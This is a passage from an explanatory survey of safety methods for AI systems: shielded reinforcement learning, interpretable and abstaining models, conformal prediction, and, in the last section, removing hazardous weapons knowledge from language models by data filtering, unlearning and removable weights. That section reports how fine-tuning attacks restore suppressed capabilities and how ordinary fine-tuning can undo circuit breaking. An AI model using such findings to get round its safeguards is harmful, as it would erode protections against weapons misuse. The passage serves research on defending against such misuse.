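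The engineer first models the environment as a Markov decision process, keeping only the features that matter for safety. For a robot near a staircase, the model needs the robot's position and its chance of slipping, but not the colour of the carpet. The engineer then specifies the event to avoid and its highest acceptable probability, for example a 5% chance of a fall within the next 15 steps.

A program next calculates the risk of every action *a* in every state *s*:

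risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (lowest achievable probability of harm from *s*′)

The sum runs over all the states *s*′ that the action might lead to, and the last term assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Like formal verification, the calculation covers every case in the model. Actions at or below the threshold form the safe set for that state.

Suppose the robot is beside the stairs. If it drives along the edge, it has a 10% chance of falling and a 90% chance of reaching a spot from which the lowest achievable risk is 2%. The total risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 11.8%. If it first moves away from the edge, it is certain to reach a spot with a risk of 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield forbids the first action and allows the second.

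A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield limits the agent to safe actions, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. If no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows the least risky one. Other designs hand control to a backup controller.

The experiments used two small grid maps. On the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it fell in only a few times, whereas an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training, even after it had learned to earn a reasonable reward. On the second, an adversary patrolled the map, and the shield was designed on the assumption that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded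 one never learned to avoid capture. Shielding therefore did not always reduce reward, because preventing captures let the agent focus on the task.

### When the model is wrong or incomplete

A shield's guarantee, like the proofs about aircraft, is only as reliable as its model and written rule. It also requires sensors that identify the agent's state correctly and a calculation that covers enough future steps.

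Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated crossroads to test how a shield's lookahead affects safety. The agent picks one of two roads and must follow it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but risks leading to an unsafe state. Without a shield, 40.1% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe. A shield with a 100-step lookahead reduced this to 0.0%, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A lookahead of 75 steps or fewer made no difference. The agent could choose only at the junction, and there the shorter lookahead counted too little of the risk for the shield to block the risky road.

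Their shield also ignores the risks that the agent has already taken. With a threshold of 5%, an agent could take a 5% risk again and again, and over twenty such risks the chance of harm is 64%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a risk budget. The budget starts at the total probability of harm that the engineer permits, and the shield allows an action only if the expected budget needed afterwards is no larger than what remains.

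The probabilities are the hardest part of the model to get right, because engineers usually have to estimate them from data. If a robot passes a staircase 50 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of the risk of a slip is zero, so the shield will allow the move. But by the rule of three, the true risk could be as high as 6%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore estimate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values within the ranges. They proved that this shield keeps the agent within the permitted risk if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, which they set to hold with 95% confidence. In tests on a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, shields built from single estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. Shields built from ranges met it, but the agents earned less reward. On one Pac-Man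 map, however, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety test used only 15 episodes per trained agent, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

Their method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state. Brorholt and colleagues removed this requirement by having the agent estimate transition probabilities while it learned the task, starting from a map of the possible transitions. They rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes. The agent ignored the shield on the 5% of steps when it explored at random, because an early shield based on little data could otherwise keep it from ever learning that a route was safe.

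The effect of not knowing the true probabilities varied by task. In a task that rewards an agent for moving close to a gravity well, 99.2% of the unshielded agent's episodes were unsafe. A shield built from the true probabilities cut this to 4.5%, and the agent kept about two-thirds of its reward. The shield built from estimates cut it to 3.9%, but the agent kept only about a quarter of its reward. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with shields built from estimates, which was above the 5% threshold. The agent had found a mediocre route early on, and later shields kept it on that route because the alternatives were unexplored and so looked riskier.

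### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Some shields need no model of how the environment changes. They check only the next step against written rules, such as "do not enter a square occupied by a pedestrian", so they may allow a car to accelerate towards a crossing until it is too late to brake.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) extended such shields to options, manoeuvres of several steps such as driving to the next junction on the left. A network called a critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete a manoeuvre safely. After each step, training moves this estimate towards the probability that the step was safe, multiplied by the estimated probability that the rest of the manoeuvre will be safe. The shield then makes the agent less likely to choose manoeuvres with low estimates but, unlike the shields above,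 doesn't necessarily rule them out.

They tested it on two grid maps of a town. The larger map, 43 by 43 squares, has a military zone that the agent must never enter and pedestrians who appear during school hours. On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move, which imitates a vehicle's momentum. They trained each method ten times, for 500,000 steps each time. The critic learned either during this training ("online") or beforehand. The table gives the relative reduction in safety violations during training.

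| Map | Compared with | Critic learned online | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | same manoeuvres, no safety measure | 87% | violations near zero |
| Large | Lagrangian method | 83% | violations near zero |
| Small, with momentum | Lagrangian method | 80% | 99% |
| Small, with momentum | penalty in the reward | 79% | 99% |
| Small, with momentum | one-step shield | 75% | 98% |

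The shielded agents also learned to reach the goal about as well as the best of the other agents. On the large map, agents trained with the one-step shield or the reward penalty also had few violations, but only because they never learned to complete the task. A low violation count is therefore not very informative unless the reward is reported too.

The online figures are the more reliable guide for an agent that has to learn in the real world, because training a critic beforehand requires experience of manoeuvres, including unsafe ones. In tuning runs on the large map, the Lagrangian agent committed about 770 violations in 500,000 steps, so a cut of 83% would still leave roughly 130. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors free of noise.

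### From simulators to a real floor

Simulation lets researchers compare methods under identical conditions, so the relative reductions are credible for the maps tested. The absolute rates do not transfer to other settings, because the map's designer chose how often pedestrians appear and how slippery the tiles are.

Shields that need a full model are also hard to scale to large problems. Brorholt and colleagues used environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems, and they regard writing the model as the main remaining difficulty. A car's camera can produce more distinct images than any computer could list, so an engineer would first have to reduce the scene to a few quantities that matter for safety. The guarantee would then depend on how well other software measured those quantities. The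 robots in Safety-Gymnasium are more realistic, with continuous movement and simulated physics, but Ji and colleagues warn that results there may not carry over to complex real applications.

Chow and colleagues ran a constrained policy on a real robot. The cost measured the energy of collisions, so the limit allowed the robot to brush against a wall but not ram it. They used a method from control theory to divide the overall cost limit into a limit for each step, and added a final layer to the network that changes each action by the smallest amount needed to stay within that step's limit. In simulation, this policy reached its goal more often than a Lagrangian one, although none of the methods they compared brought the average cost below the limit.

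Chow and colleagues then ran the policy on a Fetch, a wheeled research robot, in an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot repeated a set of 12 trips five times, covering 500 metres in all. It avoided obstacles and people in its path, and several times it stayed put instead of squeezing past something. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. They report real-robot results only for this policy, so the test gives no relative reduction. Even if all 60 trips were free of collisions, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of 5% per trip on the failure rate.

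## Tests on recorded cases: interpretable models and models that abstain

Engineers can simulate a robot in a corridor far better than a patient with pneumonia or a borrower with debts, so they usually use recorded cases to test systems for decisions about people. Such tests supply most of the evidence for two restrictions. One limits the architecture to models simple enough for a person to read, and the other has the model abstain on some cases.

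### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

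share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Searches like this can be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that models built to be as small as possible took significantly longer to train.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

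score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

For a patient, *f*₁ might convert age into risk points and *f*₂ might do the same for temperature. A doctor can view each function as a graph. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability, so a score of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. If a very high fever adds one point, the score becomes −1.2 and the risk rises to 23%. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, each of which a doctor can view as a heat map.

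### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another model, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. In the records, asthma patients did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home.

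The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simple additive model in which every curve is a straight line. On one data set, this choice reduced the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

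In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied a more flexible additive model to the project's records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used data on 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. The new model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was visible on a graph, and an expert could delete or redraw the curve. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed.

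Testing on held-out records would not have caught any of this, because asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care and survived, so a model that rated them low-risk scored well. Caruana (2022) observes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. For the same reason, correcting the asthma curve would probably lower the model's score on recorded cases, and only a trial could measure how many deaths the correction prevented.

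### Rudin's argument and the price of readability

Rudin argues against the common practice of keeping a black box for high-stakes decisions and adding a second, simpler model to explain them. The explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may rely on different features. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, and an explanation might reproduce its outputs using race, which is correlated with both.

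Rudin adds that complicated models make mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, needs more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The rule list above needs only age, sex and prior offences, and its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require sellers to report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative.

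Both proposals matter most if readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, which Rudin claims mainly for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). Recent comparisons largely support this. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. AUCs ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440, with the additive model at 0.8430. Including two features that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease, such as a chest scan, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best and worst models. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared methods on 40 data sets, 16 of them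 synthetic. A compact model built from readable patterns came within 0.014 of the black-box methods' mean AUC, and an additive model did slightly better than the compact one.

In some tests, however, black boxes scored higher than readable models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900. The paper argues that an accurate black box with a good explanation method can keep that advantage and still reveal most of what the readable model would have. The simplest models can do much worse. On one of seven data sets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while a black box scored 0.974. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932. If one readable model performs badly, a developer should therefore try others before giving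 up on readability.

### Concept bottlenecks for images

The usual reply to Rudin is that images and text have no meaningful columns. A separate risk curve for each pixel would be useless to a doctor, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

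A concept bottleneck model attempts this with two networks. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, and the second makes the decision from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. It was wrong on 24% of photographs when the two networks were trained in sequence and on 20% when they were trained together, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

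A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that concept, and the grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially. However, both their study and the more recent *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated the corrections by inserting the recorded true values, whereas real users would sometimes be wrong.

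It is also doubtful that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the bird data in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. When they gave a classifier the human annotations for each photograph instead of a model's concept scores, it identified only 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the annotations are noisy and a yes-or-no label loses detail. But when the researchers restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the extra information had come from outside the patch that should have determined the concept.

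A score labelled "wing colour" may therefore partly encode the species as a whole. Researchers call this leakage, and it undermines the main safety benefit of the design. A person who corrects the wing-colour score also overwrites the species information hidden in it, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such corrections can reduce accuracy.

### Exposing errors and reducing them

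The pneumonia case shows that readability can expose a dangerous error before anyone uses the model. There is only weak evidence that it also reduces errors once a model is in use.

With a single threshold for everyone, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' additive model detected 75% of past heart attacks in women and 89% in men. They edited the curves that involved sex and adjusted the baseline for each group, which reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to one but slightly increased false alarms. They closed the gap equally well in a black-box model by setting separate thresholds for men and women, although the additive model made the cause of the gap easier to see.

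*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some participants saw how the model calculated them. Those who saw a simple, two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped. Seeing the calculation also made people worse at correcting large errors, such as inflated prices for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely reason is information overload, because the difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note saying that these apartments were unusual.

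The participants were members of the public making quick estimates. Experts with time to inspect every curve for faults, as in the pneumonia case, have an easier task. The evidence therefore supports using readability to check a model before release more than relying on it for protection during use.

### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

In the simplest form of abstention, also known as selective prediction, an engineer sets a confidence threshold, and the system refers every case in which the model's confidence falls below it to a person. Abstention does not require anyone to understand the model.

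Suppose a model errs on 80 of 1,000 cases, a failure rate of 8%. It then refers the 200 cases it is least confident about to human reviewers, and these contain 50 of the errors. That leaves 30 errors in the 800 cases it decides, or 3.75%, a relative reduction of 53% at a coverage of 80%. If the reviewers err on 20 of the referred cases, the total is 50 errors in 1,000, or 5%, so the relative reduction for the people affected by the decisions is 37.5%.

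Referral helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it referred 200 cases at random, they would contain about 16 errors, and the failure rate on the rest would still be 8%. People must also make fewer errors on the referred cases than the model would. In this example the model would get 50 of the 200 wrong, so referral helps as long as people get fewer than a quarter of them wrong.

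A threshold can come with a statistical guarantee. The engineer tests it on calibration cases, which are recorded cases kept out of training, and calculates an upper limit on the error rate among the cases the model would decide. By the rule of three, if the threshold was fixed in advance and the model decides 300 cases without an error, the limit is 1%. A stricter threshold leaves fewer decided cases, which eventually weakens the guarantee. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this with images of skin lesions and tumour tissue. On the tissue images, they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration cases than with 1,000.

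### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model that assigns a probability to each answer.

The engineer takes *n* calibration cases and gives each a score:

*s* = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A high score means that the correct answer surprised the model. If α is the permitted share of misses, the engineer sorts the scores and finds the cut-off *q*, which is the score at position

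⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score would be at most *q*.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the model gives a skin lesion a 70% chance of being a mole, 20% of being melanoma and 10% of being a wart. The set is then {mole, melanoma}. A hospital might refer any case with more than one diagnosis in its set.

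The guarantee is

P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although an inaccurate model produces larger sets.

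This 90% is an average over all patients and all calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that a particular deployment can fall below its target. With 99 calibration cases, the true figure for a deployment has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

The guarantee also does not cover the cases that the system decides alone. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a test with two possible results. A system could include the correct answer in 90% of cases by giving only the correct answer in 80%, only the wrong answer in 10% and both answers in 10%. It could also reach 90% by giving both answers in 90% of cases and only the wrong answer in the rest, so every decision it made alone would be wrong. They therefore recommend a confidence threshold with its own guarantee when the aim is to select reliable predictions.

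### Subgroups and distribution shift

An average of 90% can hide large differences between groups. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack data, the set contained the correct answer for 94% of women but only 86% of men, and for 99% of people under 40 but only 82% of those aged 60 or over. The system referred 59% of the oldest group, who were at highest risk, and when it gave them a single answer, that answer was wrong 44% of the time. In Mehrtens and colleagues' skin images, sets contained the correct answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

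The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately. This brought every group in the heart-attack data to 90%, but referrals in the oldest group rose to 71%. The system therefore gave a single answer in only 29% of that group's cases. Since 10% of all the group's cases are misses, about 35% of those single answers would still be wrong.

Separate calibration also needs enough cases in each group. With 60 recorded cases of a rare disease and a 99% target, the formula sets the threshold at the 61st smallest score. There are only 60 scores, so the system can meet the target only by listing every possible answer. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found that several methods designed to protect subgroups in hospital data often relied on much larger sets of possible answers. Their method, which pools cases with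 similar patterns of error, reduced the gaps with smaller or comparable sets. No method can give a useful guarantee for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same source. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three hospitals, and its guarantee failed on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. It also failed when the frequency of each disease changed, even though the images came from the original hospitals.

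The size of the failure is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a target of 90% of prediction sets containing the correct answer. That share fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but did not show which would fail badly. Models that relied heavily on a single feature tended to have the largest drops, although the task with the 0.1-point drop was an exception.

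### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether the person receiving a case will do any better. Learning to defer compares the two, and refers a case when

P(person is right) > P(model is right)

If the model is 70% likely to be right about an X-ray and a radiologist only 60%, the model should handle the case, although a threshold of 80% would refer it to the radiologist. If the model is 90% likely to be right and the radiologist 98%, the radiologist should handle it.

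To learn when to defer to clinicians, a system needs past cases with the model's predictions, the clinicians' diagnoses and the true disease labels, so that it can compare how the model and the clinicians performed (*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*). Google DeepMind (2023) tested one such system, CoDoC, on a large set of UK mammograms. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical workflow, without missing more cancers.

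Google DeepMind describes the setting as hypothetical. The clinicians had made their diagnoses in their ordinary work, without knowing that an AI system would later select cases for them. If the system were in use, clinicians would see a more difficult mix of cases, and any AI opinion shown to them could sway their judgement. Randomised screening trials, in which working clinics route mammograms by AI risk score, provide a stronger test.

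### Language models and medical questions

Language models can abstain in words, for instance by answering that they lack enough information. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two medical collections. They used four versions of each question, with or without an option to abstain and with or without a detail needed to answer it. A model that detects its own uncertainty should abstain far more often when the detail is missing.

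Even highly accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Adding an explicit option to abstain generally increased their uncertainty much more than removing the essential detail did, so the models were responding more to the format of the question than to the gap in the evidence. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step helped much. The tests included models such as GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best systems of late 2026, so current failure rates may be different.

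Machcha and colleagues also applied conformal prediction, and found that models were generally less accurate and abstained more often when the prediction sets were larger. A hospital could therefore use set size to decide when to refer a question. However, the method requires the probability of each possible answer, which OpenAI did not release for its reasoning models. It also requires a fixed list of answers, and there is none when a patient describes symptoms in a chat.

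## Attack tests of language models: hazardous knowledge and behaviour removed in training

A correct answer from a language model can do harm if the person asking wants to make a weapon. A determined user will keep rewording a request until the model helps, so testers attack the model themselves and measure how often they succeed and how much effort they need.

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it refuse dangerous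 requests. Neither refusal training nor classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs remove the underlying knowledge.

### Removed and suppressed capabilities

A capability is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but the weights still hold most of what the capability requires, and removed if the model would have to learn it afresh. Because both kinds of model may fail the same exam, testers fine-tune each one on the hazardous subject and measure how much text it needs to match a model that has no safeguard. A suppressed capability comes back quickly. The difference between suppression and removal is one of degree, since enough text and computing power can teach a model almost anything.

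It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain and which the developer cannot recall.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering changes only the training data, from which developers delete hazardous text before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

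O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that test the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

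The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modest barrier in absolute terms, because each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect attackers to find good training text harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

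Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test could hardly have shown a large effect. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

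Distribution shift can also weaken a filter. A large model prompted with a definition of harmful content was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. When the researchers added it as a second stage to check real documents, the filter stopped working and the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is wasteful if only one paragraph is hazardous, and a filter that tolerates such paragraphs lets the model learn from them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The loss for a passage becomes

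ℒ = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*ₜ

where *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the other version, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, which overlaps with medicine, but no worse in other subjects.

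One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with blank markers refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The blank-marker model probably did better because a model can easily learn to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. However, the blank-marker model could not reliably tell one medical speciality from another, so this approach would not suit a developer who wants different rules for different hazardous subjects.

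Commercial practice is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual or otherwise unsuitable content and sensitive personal data, and lists filters for individual harms as future work.

### Unlearning after training

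Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights, which avoids the expense of pretraining again. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the network passes to the next. It minimises

‖*h*(hazardous text) − *c***u**‖² + α‖*h*(ordinary text) − *h*₀(ordinary text)‖²

where *h* is the layer's activation in the model being changed and *h*₀ is the activation in the original. The first term pushes activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless random direction **u**, with *c* setting their size. The second keeps activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. A third, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens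 when it reads hazardous text.

These methods can look better than filtering until someone attacks the model. Rathi and Radford's RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of their filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A test without an attack would have wrongly ranked RMU above filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt on an 800-million-parameter model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, so a company that adapted such a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard without meaning to. These results suggest that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

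Circuit breaking covers a gap that filtering leaves open. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, a filtered model could use it, but models with circuit breaking mostly could not. The gap in filtering grows as models become able to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help, though a novice might still benefit from having it explained. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best results across their individual tests, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at the same time.

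### Confining a capability to removable weights

Filtering also depends on correct labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less strict filter would have kept more useful text but let more hazardous text through.

An alternative is to train on everything but steer the hazardous knowledge into a small set of weights that developers can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach and tested it on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, using just 20 words related to virology to decide which updates to steer. After deletion and then retraining on virology text, the model's loss on hazardous biology was still 0.182 higher, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token was 17% lower. On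 ordinary web text, its loss was 0.032 higher and that probability was 3% lower.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method by treating text in three ways during training:

- On text labelled hazardous, they set the gradient to zero for all the shared weights, so only the dedicated weights learn.
- On text labelled safe, they switch the dedicated weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
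- On text with no clear label, every weight is active and learns.

The method sets the dedicated weights to zero after training. It tolerates missing labels because the dedicated weights soon become good at the hazardous subject, and unlabelled hazardous text then mainly updates those weights. In a test that removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and preserving general knowledge, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

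Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every block of the network, so that a layer's output is

*h*_out = Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

Here *E*₁ is the general-purpose part, which is always on, and each other *E*ᵢ is a module that the developer switches on (*m*ᵢ = 1) or off (*m*ᵢ = 0). Four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each combination. A developer could turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

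Roland and colleagues score each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it performed equally well, so a score of 0.6 matches an ordinary model 60% of the way through. When every document was correctly labelled, the modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering. When half the labels were missing, models scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Even 0.60 is far from complete ignorance, partly because general skill with language helps a model predict text on any subject.

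In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size. Roland and colleagues caution that this gap is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and that larger models still have more knowledge of the removed subjects than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models. Nobody yet knows whether teaching a model trained this way to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate, because making vaccines and making weapons draw on much of the same biology.

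The table compares how much fine-tuning text an attacker needs to restore a removed subject, as a multiple of the amount needed after RMU. The biology results come from Shilov and colleagues' experiment and the medical ones from Rathi and Radford's.

| Measure | Biology, 254 million parameters | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 (13 million tokens) | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 6.5 to 7.1 | 1.5 |
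| Filtering tokens, left out of the loss | not tested | 3 |
| Filtering tokens, replaced by a marker | not tested | 13 |
| Removable weights | 7.1 | not tested |

Every alternative lasted longer than unlearning, but the advantage of document filtering varied widely. The 7.1 in that row came from a strict filter that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A developer therefore cannot treat O'Brien and colleagues' tenfold advantage as typical without knowing how much text the filter removes and which unlearning method it is compared with.

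### Adversarial training

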